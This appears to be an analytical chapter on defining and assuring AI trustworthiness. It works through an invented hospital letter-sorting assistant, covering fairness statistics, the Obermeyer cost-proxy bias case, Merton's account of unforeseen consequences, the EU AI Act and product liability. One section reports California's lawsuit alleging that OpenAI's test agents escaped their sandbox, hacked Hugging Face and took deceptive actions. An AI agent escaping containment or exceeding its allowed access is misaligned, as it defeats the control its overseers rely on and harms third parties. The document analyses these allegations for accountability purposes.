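The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, has published several reports on making trustworthiness measurable. One of them, *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory et al., 2025), starts from what users require and derives technical requirements that developers can trace back to it. In its clinical example, the clinician is the user and specifies the accuracy. If the hospital followed that example literally, the clerks, as the users, would set the requirements and the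 patients would have no say.

Some desired outcomes are hard to measure. Adel and colleagues point out that two clinicians can receive the same explanation and disagree about whether it is acceptable. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to evaluate explanations: real users can try them on the real task, lay people can choose between them in a simpler experiment, or developers can use a proxy measure such as the size of a decision tree. The hospital could use the first approach by giving clerks some letters that the assistant had marked wrongly and counting how many errors they caught.

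The table shows how some of the wishes in the invented example might look after the third step.

| Stakeholders | Wish | Measure | Baseline | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients | To see a specialist in time | Days from letter to appointment | Not yet measured | To be set with the specialists |
| Urgent patients | Not to have their letters overlooked | Share of urgent letters missed | 10% | At most 5% |
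| Patients who need an interpreter | The same care as other patients | Share of their urgent letters missed | Not yet measured | At most 5% |
| Ordinary patients | Not to lose appointments to false alarms | Days from letter to appointment | Not yet measured | No longer than now |
| Clerks | Reasons they can check | Share of the assistant's errors they catch | None, because the task is new | To be agreed with the clerks |
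| Managers | Faster sorting | Days to sort a letter | Five | One |

The hospital needs to measure the missing baselines before the assistant is in use, because it can't easily measure its old performance afterward. Bach explains that DNV defines AI risk as the risk of a system with AI minus its risk without AI. The same subtraction applies to benefits. For example, 40 missed letters a year would sound like a failure to anyone who didn't know that staff miss 80.

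### One test, different verdicts

Suppose the hospital tests the assistant on 600 urgent letters and it misses 12, or 2%, which is well within the 5% limit. But six of those 12 are among the 60 letters about patients who need an interpreter, a miss rate of 10%. The other six are among the remaining 540 letters.

NPL's researchers regard any measurement without a stated uncertainty as incomplete. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024) add that a medical practitioner can't make an informed decision about a test result without one. A 95% confidence interval is a common way of stating it. If the hospital repeated the test many times on fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, suits small numbers of misses. For an observed rate *p* in *n* letters, with *z*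 = 1.96, its limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Urgent letters | Number | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 600 | 12 | 2% | 1.1% to 3.5% |
| Patients who need an interpreter | 60 | 6 | 10% | 4.7% to 20.1% |
| Other patients | 540 | 6 | 1.1% | 0.5% to 2.4% |

The assistant passes or fails depending on whose outcome the managers wrote down. If they wrote "at most 5% of urgent letters", it passes, because the whole interval is below 5%.

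If they wrote "at most 5% for patients who need an interpreter", whether the assistant passes would depend on the burden of proof. The observed rate is twice the limit, so the hospital has not shown that the assistant meets it. But the hospital has not quite shown a breach either, because the interval starts just below 5%. An assistant with a true miss rate of 5% would miss six or more of 60 letters about 8% of the time. The threshold should therefore specify whether the hospital must show that the limit is met or may release the assistant unless a test shows a breach. The first rule is stricter and makes more sense for a limit that protects patients.

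If the managers wrote "the same miss rate as for other patients", the assistant clearly fails. If the two kinds of letter were equally easy for it, six or more of the 12 misses would fall among these 60 letters in fewer than one test in 1,000. But the managers should name such groups in advance, because dividing the results in enough ways will turn up a group that did badly by chance.

The test also included too few of these letters for this method to show that the assistant met the group's limit. Even if the assistant had missed none of the 60, the interval would have reached about 6%.

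The missing baseline matters here too. If staff also miss 10% of this group's urgent letters, the assistant would give patients who need an interpreter faster sorting but the same miss rate, while the rate for other patients would fall to about 1%.

### Recording conflicts and who settled them

The managers could try to fix the problem by lowering the score at which a letter counts as urgent, but only for patients who need an interpreter. This would reduce disparate impact but introduce disparate treatment, two measures of fairness that Levene and colleagues describe. Disparate impact occurs when a system's results systematically disadvantage one group, as they do now. Disparate treatment occurs when people who are alike except for a sensitive attribute get different results, as they would if two identical letters went into different piles because one patient needed an interpreter.

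*KAISEN* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing clinical risk models, notes that the most studied fairness criteria are incompatible under realistic conditions. More testing therefore won't settle which of them a hospital should meet. The tool measures all of them and leaves the institution to decide which violations are unacceptable. The hospital's record should state the options, the choice, who made it and why, and any objections from the patients concerned. An assessor can then see that the hospital made the decision itself rather than accepting the supplier's default.

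### When the measure differs from the wish

The most serious error in this work is to measure something convenient that differs from what people want. The best-known example comes from US health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that chose patients for a programme of extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered roughly 200 million people a year.

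The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients whose risk scores were above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctors for consideration. The researchers compared the scores with the patients' later health and costs. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. They then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap disappeared. In the simulation, the Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

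The algorithm's developers had trained it to predict medical costs, as a stand-in for medical need, without using race. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so an audit that compared predicted with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

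Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Doctors' judgment corrected little of the original bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band. The hospital's managers should not assume that clerks will catch the assistant's errors either.

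The manufacturer confirmed the finding on its own data for about 3.7 million patients. When the two groups worked together to predict a combination of health and cost, the researchers' measure of bias fell by 84%. Predicting cost had made some sense, since the programme was partly meant to save money, but it served insurers' desired outcome better than patients'.

#### What later work found

When a model predicts a poor stand-in for the desired outcome, giving it more information can make its results worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two models to predict costs from a synthetic version of the same data, which Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. One model used 150 pieces of information about each patient, including past costs and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that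 described current health. The simpler model found more high-need patients at every programme size and enrolled more Black patients. The extra information helps to predict which patients will have high costs, and these are not always the patients who will be ill.

The choice of measure also affects whether greater fairness appears to reduce accuracy. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) reports that developers could reduce the disparity in the Obermeyer case without losing accuracy if accuracy meant predicting health. This result did not hold when accuracy meant predicting costs. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) adds that a model trained on costs overestimated women's illnesses relative to men's by 0.73 conditions. The gap did not appear in a model trained on health, and a check for race alone would have missed it.

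Counting chronic conditions is an imperfect way to measure illness. According to *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026), doctors often fail to record anaemia even after repeated abnormal results, and recording may partly depend on how much contact patients have with the health service. If Black patients had less contact, the count may have understated their illness, and the gap could be wider than the 2019 figures suggest. Blood tests in the original study also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, so the main finding does not rest on diagnoses alone.

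*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) offers a statistical test for some of these errors. The developer names one or more acceptable stand-ins for the real target and something the system should not predict, such as race. The system passes if its average prediction error is reliably larger for the forbidden target than for every acceptable one. In an admissions example, the algorithm passed for gender but not for race. Failing is inconclusive, and Coston does not present the method as a test of fairness. The invented assistant could pass by predicting urgency far better than it predicts who needs an interpreter, and still miss 10% of that group's urgent letters.

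#### Stand-ins at the hospital

At the invented hospital, staff had sorted 10% of past urgent letters into the wrong pile. If the supplier trained the assistant on those piles, the assistant may have learned the staff's mistakes. A test against the same piles would then count each repeated mistake as a correct answer, so senior doctors need to judge the letters afresh for the test.

The miss rate is the other stand-in, since it measures how well letters are sorted, while patients want timely appointments. The hospital could follow a sample of patients from letter to appointment and check, for each group separately, whether correct sorting shortens the wait. The sample need not be huge. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that needed only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to compare cost and health as targets in the Obermeyer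 case.

### Measuring benefits as well as harms

Much assurance work would never test whether waits got shorter. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, a Digital Trust Council paper, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a general failing. They compared ten instruments, including the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, NIST's framework and a corporate toolkit, and found that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. Organisations that meet the minimum standard for avoiding harm therefore have little reason to do more.

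They argue for measuring benefits because any real system carries some risk, and there is no reason to accept risk without some benefit. They propose independent certification in tiers, with higher tiers requiring stronger evidence of good outcomes.

The two-part definition requires the desired outcomes because an assessment that checked only for harm could pass an assistant that left patients waiting as long as before.

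The evidence for the general claim is weaker. The ten instruments do not include rules for medical devices, where regulators do weigh benefits against risks. The paper's text calls outcome assurance "absent", but it rates eight of the ten instruments "partial" for impact. The paper compares documents, so it can't show that certification would improve outcomes.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply to the objection that certification is impractical by noting that leading developers already produce test results, monitoring logs and incident records. But most of these concern outputs and risks. They would support the lowest tier, which does not require evidence of benefit, but the harder measurements would remain to be done. A system could then be certified as trustworthy without evidence of the benefit that, by the paper's own argument, justifies its use.

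Benefits are also harder to attribute than errors. If waits fell after the hospital introduced the assistant, the cause might be two newly hired specialists. The hospital could introduce the assistant in half its clinics first and compare them with the rest, which would be much more informative than comparing waits before and after. It should report the results by group, since a large average benefit can hide a group that gains nothing. Under those conditions, measuring benefits is worthwhile even for an organisation that never seeks a certificate.

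### The problem of low expectations

Asking people what they want still allows a system to meet low expectations while treating people badly, which is the weakness of the ISO/IEC definition mentioned earlier. Patients who need an interpreter might say they were satisfied with a 10% miss rate. A supplier could also make its product easier to certify by warning everyone that it makes mistakes, because the warning would lower their expectations.

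Part of the reply is that "expect" can mean "predict" or "think should happen". Patients may predict that the hospital will overlook their letters but think it shouldn't. The managers should ask about the second meaning, with questions such as "What should happen to your letter?"

That doesn't help people who have stopped believing they are owed anything better, so the standard for them has to come from somewhere other than their own answers. DNV's definition of responsible practice, quoted by Bach, refers to stakeholders' "legitimate interests, fundamental rights, and justified trust". A patient who has given up hope of timely treatment still has a legitimate interest in it.

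But someone then has to decide which interests are legitimate, and managers could use that power to overrule the patients they claim to protect. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want affected communities to define benefit. The two positions are compatible if the hospital sets a minimum that applies even to groups that expect less, and lets each group ask for more. For patients who need an interpreter, the minimum could be the 5% limit that applies to everyone else. They might also ask for something the managers had not thought of, such as a phone call in their own language to confirm the letter has arrived.

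## Deciding what counts as unforeseen and undesirable

Once the managers of the invented hospital have settled which outcomes they want, they still have to deal with the other half of the definition, which forbids unforeseen undesirable implications. Suppose the assistant has five effects in its first year that nobody asked for:

- It misses a larger share of urgent letters about patients who need an interpreter than of other urgent letters.
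- Family doctors learn which phrases it ranks highly and word their letters to match.
- Clerks lose practice at judging urgency themselves.
- Patients' letters leak from the system.
- Patients with ordinary letters wait longer for an appointment.

Whether each effect breaches the definition depends on what the managers mean by "unforeseen", "undesirable" and "implication".

### Unforeseen: by whom, by when and in what detail

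The managers first need to decide whose knowledge counts. One of the supplier's engineers might know that the model handles translated text badly and never mention it. If only the managers' knowledge counted, the hospital could call the effect unforeseen even though the person best placed to prevent it had foreseen it. The contract should therefore treat an effect as foreseen if project staff on either side knew of it, and require them to record what they know in the register of identified effects.

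A dated register also guards against people wrongly claiming later that they foresaw an outcome. In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert K. Merton discussed how hard it is to tell afterwards whether people intended what happened. He gave the example of a rider who falls off a horse and declares that he was simply dismounting. Similarly, if a manager insists a year later that everyone knew about the translated letters, the claim is unconvincing without a dated entry to support it.

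Release is the natural cut-off date because it is the managers' last chance to decline to expose patients to the system. But suppliers update their products, and an update can cause effects that no earlier register could have mentioned, so each version needs its own date. The managers shouldn't use a later date to defend a claim about an earlier version. If the first version had an effect that was missing from its register, the effect still counts as unforeseen for that version, even if the managers add it before the next update.

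The level of detail in an entry is the easiest part to abuse. An entry such as "the assistant may make mistakes" covers almost anything that could go wrong but doesn't help anyone prevent it. But no register could list every specific event. Kapusta and colleagues note that people expect a self-driving car to avoid a collision even in the unlikely event that a passenger jet lands on the highway. Its developers should have considered large, unfamiliar obstacles, though they need not have imagined the jet.

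A usable entry lies between these extremes. It identifies who would be affected, how the effect would happen and roughly how large it would be, so that someone could measure it or act on it. "The assistant may miss more urgent letters from the clinic that sends translations, because translators phrase symptoms differently" meets that standard. If the managers predicted a miss rate slightly above 5% and the true rate was 10%, they foresaw the effect but not its size, and they should treat the excess as unforeseen.

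### Three grades of foresight

An effect is foreseen if the register contained it in enough detail. If it did not, the effect was either reasonably foreseeable but missed, because a competent and diligent party would have identified it, or unforeseeable, because no such party would have. Merton's article helps to separate the missed from the unforeseeable, since it analyses why people fail to anticipate the consequences of what they do. He gave five reasons:

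- Lack of knowledge. Sometimes nobody knows enough to predict the result. In other cases people could find out, but they have to act before they have spent the time and effort.
- Error. People misjudge a situation, or assume that what worked before will work again. A supplier whose product did well at a hospital with few translated letters might expect the same result elsewhere.
- What Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". People want the immediate result so much that they don't consider other effects. Managers desperate to end the five-day sorting delay might not ask what else will change.
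- Basic values. People do what their values demand without asking where it leads. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic of hard work and self-denial, which led to the accumulation of wealth and so undermined itself.
- Predictions that change behaviour. A public forecast becomes part of the situation it describes. Merton suggested that Marx's predictions about capitalism had encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the developments he predicted. If the hospital announced that the assistant rarely misses an urgent letter, clerks might stop looking for the ones it does miss.

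Of the reasons on Merton's list, only a lack of knowledge readily makes an effect unforeseeable, and only if a diligent party could not have obtained the knowledge in time. The others mostly describe people who could have known better. Merton was explaining why people fail to foresee effects, not assigning blame, so an assessor who uses his list still has to decide how much effort the hospital should have made. It is reasonable to expect more effort for a system that can delay cancer treatment than for one that sorts the canteen's post.

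Hindsight makes this judgment harder, because almost anything can seem foreseeable once people know what went wrong. An assessor should rely only on material that existed before the release date. Better still, the hospital could give that material to a competent outsider who doesn't know what happened and ask what might go wrong. If the outsider identifies the effect, the hospital could probably have done so too. One outsider's failure to identify it is only weak evidence that it was unforeseeable.

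### Undesirable: to whom and above what threshold

Merton also warned against assuming that unforeseen consequences are bad, so undesirability needs its own test. Here, an effect is undesirable if some stakeholder has reason to object to it, which is a narrower test than whether anyone dislikes it. A doctor who resents having to type letters may dislike the assistant, but a patient who waits longer for treatment because of it has a reason to object that others can recognise.

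The longer waits show why the managers also need a threshold. Suppose the hospital has a fixed number of specialist appointments, shared by all patients, and every one is taken. Moving an urgent patient forward then delays someone else, even if the assistant makes no mistakes. There are 39,200 ordinary letters a year and 800 urgent ones, a ratio of 49 to 1. If every urgent patient were seen 49 days sooner, the others would each wait one day longer on average.

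Most people would probably accept that exchange. But the threshold suggested earlier was that ordinary patients should wait "no longer than now", and under these assumptions any gain for urgent patients would breach it. The managers can add appointments or allow ordinary patients a small delay. If they choose the delay, they should include representatives of ordinary patients in setting its limit before release, and check that it doesn't fall mainly on a few of them.

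### Implication: the effects of a system that works

"Implication" covers more than malfunction. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Report on the Core Principles and Opportunities for Responsible and Trustworthy AI* has separate principles for safety, which concerns harm from a system that malfunctions, and non-maleficence, which means doing no harm at all. Even a safe, secure and robust system can breach non-maleficence, for example if someone misapplies it. The report also mentions the energy that large language models use and the danger that the costs of disposing of AI hardware will fall unfairly on some countries.

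Three of the hospital's five effects can occur without a malfunction. Doctors change their wording because the assistant responds to it consistently. Clerks lose practice because the assistant does their sorting. Ordinary patients wait longer because urgent ones are seen sooner. An assessor who looked only for software faults would find none of these.

The word "implication" still needs a limit, because almost anything that happens in a hospital after the assistant's release could be blamed on it. As with benefits, the managers should compare what happened with what would probably have happened without the assistant. Longer waits after two specialists resign aren't an implication of the assistant, unless the hospital let them go because it expected the assistant to save their time.

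### Purpose, misuse and risk in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses foreseeability to define legal duties. Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation help to determine that purpose. A supplier that described the assistant as a sorting aid in the manual but advertised it as a way to choose treatments could not then deny that it intended the second use.

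Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may still result "from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems", as worded in the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*. The other systems may also be AI. The European Commission's *Recital 65*, an explanatory passage, refers to uses that result from "readily predictable human behaviour". If the assistant's instructions require clerks to check its marks, a busy clerk filing letters unopened is an obvious example of such misuse.

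Doctors who adapt their wording fit this category less well, because they aren't using the assistant. But the recital also mentions risks from the interaction between a system and its environment, which would cover them. Under the recital, the provider should use the instructions for use to describe foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks. The provider doesn't have to give the system extra training against foreseeable misuse, but is encouraged to consider it.

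The main duties, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, fall on providers of high-risk systems. A provider must:

1. identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose
2. estimate and evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse
3. evaluate other risks that come to light through monitoring after release
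4. adopt measures to address the risks identified in the first step.

The provider must repeat this process throughout the system's life and test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who makes that judgment.

Article 9 is narrower than the two-part definition. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. An effect on clerks' job satisfaction would not count unless it also threatened health, safety or fundamental rights. The article also does not forbid unforeseeable effects, which become the provider's concern when monitoring reveals them. Teichmann, in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, explains the Act's advance controls by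 precaution and proportionality. Together these principles help explain why a provider must look ahead but need not foresee everything.

#### Dates of application

Article 9 does not yet apply. The definitions in Article 3 have applied since 2 February 2025, but an amending regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

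| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, including the definitions, and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, but not those for high-risk systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Prohibitions added by the amending regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I |

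If the invented hospital were in the EU, the date when the high-risk rules began to apply would depend on how the law classified the assistant. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, but this category may not extend to letters from family doctors. Annex I covers medical devices, and the assistant might count as one. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities face a stricter rule.

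The Council of the European Union (2026) attributed the postponement to delays in producing standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's timeline, only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems had appeared as a harmonised standard by October 2026, and it concerned quality management. Providers therefore still have no harmonised standard to help them decide which remaining risks are acceptable.

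One of the new prohibitions already relies on foreseeability. It concerns AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider may not market a system intended for this purpose. It also may not market a system that lacks adequate safeguards if the system's design makes such output a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. "Reproducible" is a useful addition for anyone drafting a definition, because it separates a pattern of behaviour from a one-off result.

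### The product liability defence

EU product liability law applies a stricter test than whether a diligent party would have noticed the problem. Under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, a producer is liable for damage caused by a defective product even if it was not at fault. But the producer can escape liability through the development risk defence, by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time of marketing did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

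The new directive 2024/2853 keeps the defence and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover earlier ones. The new defence also takes account of knowledge that became available while the product was still under the manufacturer's control, and software often stays under that control through updates. Member states may remove the defence in some circumstances.

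In a 1997 case between the European Commission and the United Kingdom, the EU's Court of Justice held that the test depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, rather than on what the manufacturer knew or what is customary in the industry. A supplier could therefore lose even if it had done everything its competitors do.

Suppose a patient who needed an interpreter became seriously ill because the assistant missed an urgent letter, and a court found the assistant defective. The supplier could hardly argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, since a test that separated 60 letters from the rest had revealed the pattern. It would have a better argument if the defect were a security flaw of a kind unknown to science at the time. A patient who waited longer but suffered no injury could not claim under the directive, which compensates only for certain kinds of damage.

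### California's suit against OpenAI

A current American lawsuit shows that the level of detail at which people foresee something can matter a great deal. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the idea of AI systems run amok and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

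California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights a community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, restitution, and a $2,500 penalty from each defendant for each proven violation of the competition law.

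The complaint argues that the danger was foreseeable. OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and, the state alleges, knew that its models could take destructive and deceptive actions. The company also allegedly "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had left the test environment. Under the grades used here, OpenAI foresaw the danger if it ignored those signs, and should have foreseen it if it missed them.

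The complaint also alleges that the models behave unpredictably, which is consistent with calling the attack foreseeable. A zookeeper can't predict what an escaped tiger will do, but can foresee that someone may get hurt. The state also alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is harder to assess because the complaint's introduction doesn't specify how many of these incidents came before July. Later incidents can't show what OpenAI should have expected, though they may show a continuing danger.

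OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If every major lab has identified the challenge, it is harder to argue that the general danger was unforeseeable, though the complaint about the choice of defendant may be fair. OpenAI could still argue that knowing agents can misbehave is different from knowing that this particular environment would fail. The court has yet to rule on the state's allegations.

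### Two faults in the literal definition

Even with every word defined, the literal condition on unforeseen effects has two logical faults. Let *U* be all the undesirable implications that the assistant will turn out to have, and *F* the effects in the register on the release date. The condition is then:

*U* ⊆ *F*

In words, every undesirable implication was in the register.

One fault is that a harm the managers foresaw and accepted does not breach the condition, however serious. Adding a harm to the list of foreseen harms can only make the condition easier to meet, so a supplier has an incentive to list every conceivable harm and prevent none. Requiring specific entries makes this more work, but a supplier could still describe a privacy leak in detail and release the system anyway.

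The other fault is that nobody can check the condition when they need to. On the release date, an assessor can read *F* but cannot list *U*. To show that the condition fails, the assessor would have to name a member of *U* missing from *F*, but anyone who named it in time would add it to the register. After release, a single surprise would disprove the condition, but assessors could never prove it, however many months passed without one.

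Nobody can prove a claim about the future on the release date, including the claim that the assistant will miss at most 5% of urgent letters. But the hospital can test a sample of letters and calculate how far the result is likely to be from the true rate. It has no comparable sample of effects that nobody has thought of, so evidence about the search can support only the more modest claim that a competent search, completed by a stated date, found no undesirable implications beyond those in the register.

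### Replacing the phrase with "unacceptable risk"

The usual fix is to refer to unacceptable risks instead of "unforeseen undesirable implications", as Kapusta and colleagues do in the main claim they want an assurance case to support. This wording also covers predicted harms, so it removes the incentive to list harms and then ignore them.

It only partly solves the problem of checking. An unidentified hazard isn't in the register, so nobody can assign it a probability or a severity. But if the hospital can switch off the assistant and return to manual sorting, it can limit the harm from many faults that nobody has imagined. The clerks' loss of practice at manual sorting is therefore more serious than it looks, because it weakens the protection against hazards missing from the register.

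Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the Act conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risks. Drawing on a review of research into trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, they call the EU's concept of trust simplistic and doubt that the Act can reliably produce trust among citizens. They also warn that people's trust in AI systems may not match how trustworthy the systems are.

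Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022), in *Legal Provocations for HCI*, had read the Act's original proposal in a similar way, concluding that trustworthiness for the EU is fundamentally about risk management. But they saw an advantage in this, because a legal definition means trustworthiness is no longer a matter of personal or professional opinion. Companies could no longer call their systems trustworthy if they adopted high-minded principles but did little about actual harms.

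At the hospital, the objection is strongest when the people who accept a risk are not the people who bear it. The managers might decide that a 10% miss rate for patients who need an interpreter is acceptable, given the gains for everyone else. Even if that decision were documented and defensible, those patients would have little reason to rely on the assistant, and telling them that the risk had been accepted would not change that. "Acceptable" also suggests a single yes or no, but there may be good reason to rely on the assistant for typed letters and little reason to rely on it for translated ones.

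McLeod distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. The objection's point about citizens' actual trust therefore has less force against a definition of trustworthiness. If the EU's policy failed to produce trust, that would count against the policy, but it would not show that an acceptable-risk test identifies the wrong systems as trustworthy.

The repair is still worth adopting as one condition among others. A trustworthy assistant must have acceptable risks, but an assistant that meets this condition may still be useless, or may treat one group worse than that group has reason to accept. Kapusta and colleagues partly answer the objection. They call a system "assured" only when the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the main claim and have accepted the case for it. They also want the evidence to support the confidence of people who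 are "subjected to the system". If the hospital counts patients among the relevant stakeholders, its managers can't accept a risk on everyone's behalf.

The definition drafted earlier for the hospital uses thresholds to cover serious harms that somebody predicted and a register to cover surprises, so even an unforeseeable effect breaches the definition. Because the definition describes the assistant rather than the people who chose it, a breach means that the claim of trustworthiness was wrong, even if the hospital was diligent. The grade of foresight helps to settle whether anyone was at fault.

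### The five effects classified

The table applies these distinctions to the invented hospital. Its grades assume that the managers did only what a competent party would think to do, and could change if the facts were different.

| Effect | Grade of foresight | Who has reason to object | Needs a malfunction? | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More misses for patients who need an interpreter | Foreseen if someone broke down the test results by group; otherwise foreseeable but missed | Those patients | Yes, errors concentrated in one group | At most 5% for the group |
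| Doctors word letters to rank higher | Reasonably foreseeable | Patients whose doctors don't do so | No | None yet |
| Staff lose practice | Reasonably foreseeable | Clerks, and patients if the assistant fails | No | None yet |
| Privacy leak | Foreseeable in general; a particular route may not be | Patients and family doctors | Usually | For the managers to set within data protection law |
| Longer waits for ordinary patients | Foreseeable by simple arithmetic | Ordinary patients | No | No longer than now, unless the managers revise it |

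If the register were complete enough, none of the five would breach the literal definition, because the managers could have foreseen each of them at least in outline. Under the repaired wording, the misses for patients who need an interpreter would count as a breach if their true rate exceeded 5%, whether or not anyone had predicted them. The longer waits would also count unless the managers had revised their threshold.

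The leak is the hardest to grade. Any organisation that holds 40,000 patients' letters should expect some might leak, so a general entry in the register is easy to write. If thieves used a stolen password, the register should have covered that route too. If they used a flaw that no security expert knew about, the route was unforeseeable, though the kind of harm was still foreseeable. The managers should then ask whether they had limited the damage any leak could do, for example by deleting letters the assistant no longer needed.

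### A decision procedure

When someone reports an effect, the managers can classify it by working through these steps in order:

1. Describe the effect. Record who is affected, what has changed for them and which version of the assistant was in use. Compare this with what would probably have happened without the assistant. If there is no difference, stop.
2. Ask whether any stakeholder has reason to object, and consult the people affected before answering. If nobody has, record the effect and stop.
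3. Compare it with the acceptance thresholds for individuals, for groups and in total. If it exceeds any of them, stop the use concerned until the hospital has fixed the problem, whether or not anyone foresaw it. If no threshold exists, set one with the people who bear the effect, and record that it came after release.
4. Check the register as it stood on that version's release date. If a specific entry covers the effect and its size, the effect was foreseen. If it is also within the thresholds, the claim of trustworthiness stands.
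5. If no such entry exists, the claim fails as worded. Ask a competent outsider, using only material from before the release date, whether a diligent party would have identified the effect. If so, review the whole search, because whatever hid this effect may have hidden others. If not, add the effect to the register and look for related ones.
6. Check the legal position separately. An effect may be acceptable to the hospital and still breach a law or require a report to a regulator, and one that seemed unforeseeable to the hospital may not qualify for the product liability defence.

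Doctors who adapt their wording to influence the ranking could not do so without the assistant, so the assistant causes this effect. Patients whose doctors write plainly can object, because patients with exaggerated letters get appointments before them. No threshold exists, so the managers would have to agree on one with patients and doctors, perhaps a limit on the share of letters marked urgent that specialists judge to be ordinary. If the register had no entry for this effect, the claim that the assistant is trustworthy fails, even if the miss rate is still 5%. An outsider would probably have predicted that doctors would learn which wording gets their patients appointments, so the managers should also ask what else they missed about how doctors would respond.

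## Setting the scope of the assurance work

The decision procedure only works on effects that someone notices, and assessors rarely notice what nobody asked them to examine. The definition drafted for the hypothetical hospital determines part of what they must examine. They must follow some patients as far as the appointment because the definition requires outcomes for patients. They must also separate the results for patients who need an interpreter, because it sets thresholds for groups, and check the register entries as they stood on the release date, because it refers to a register. Schneider's main definition alone would not require any of these checks.

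The definition doesn't specify what counts as part of the assistant, which letters the claim covers or how long the claim holds. The managers need a scope statement that does, and they should write it before testing begins.

### Model, system or organisation

The claim could be about the model that scores the letters, the assistant as the hospital uses it, or the organisation behind it. Each claim needs different evidence, and any one could be true while the other two are false.

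The supplier can support a claim about the model by running one test on a set of letters and showing the result to every customer. A claim about the system in use also covers the scanner, the clerks and the appointments, so it needs evidence from the hospital or a close imitation of it. A claim about an organisation concerns how it works, for example whether the supplier tests each version and acts on complaints. Evidence for this kind of claim comes from procedures, records and interviews.

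Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, is of this last kind. A certificate shows that an auditor found that the organisation manages AI in line with the standard. A supplier could hold one and still sell an assistant that misses 10% of urgent letters, since the certificate does not cover the miss rate. Papakonstantinou and colleagues quote a similar criticism by Buijsman, that a process-based approach tells people which steps an organisation took "but not what the outcome is of these steps".

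Organisations also change. The same paper notes that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team and Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division. A claim about an organisation should therefore name the teams or posts it depends on, and should lapse if those teams or posts disappear.

Evidence about the organisation is still useful because a supplier's habits give some indication of how it will handle the next version, while test results cover only the version tested. The hospital's main claim should be about the system in use, supported by narrower claims about the model and the two organisations.

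### Whether an artefact can be trustworthy

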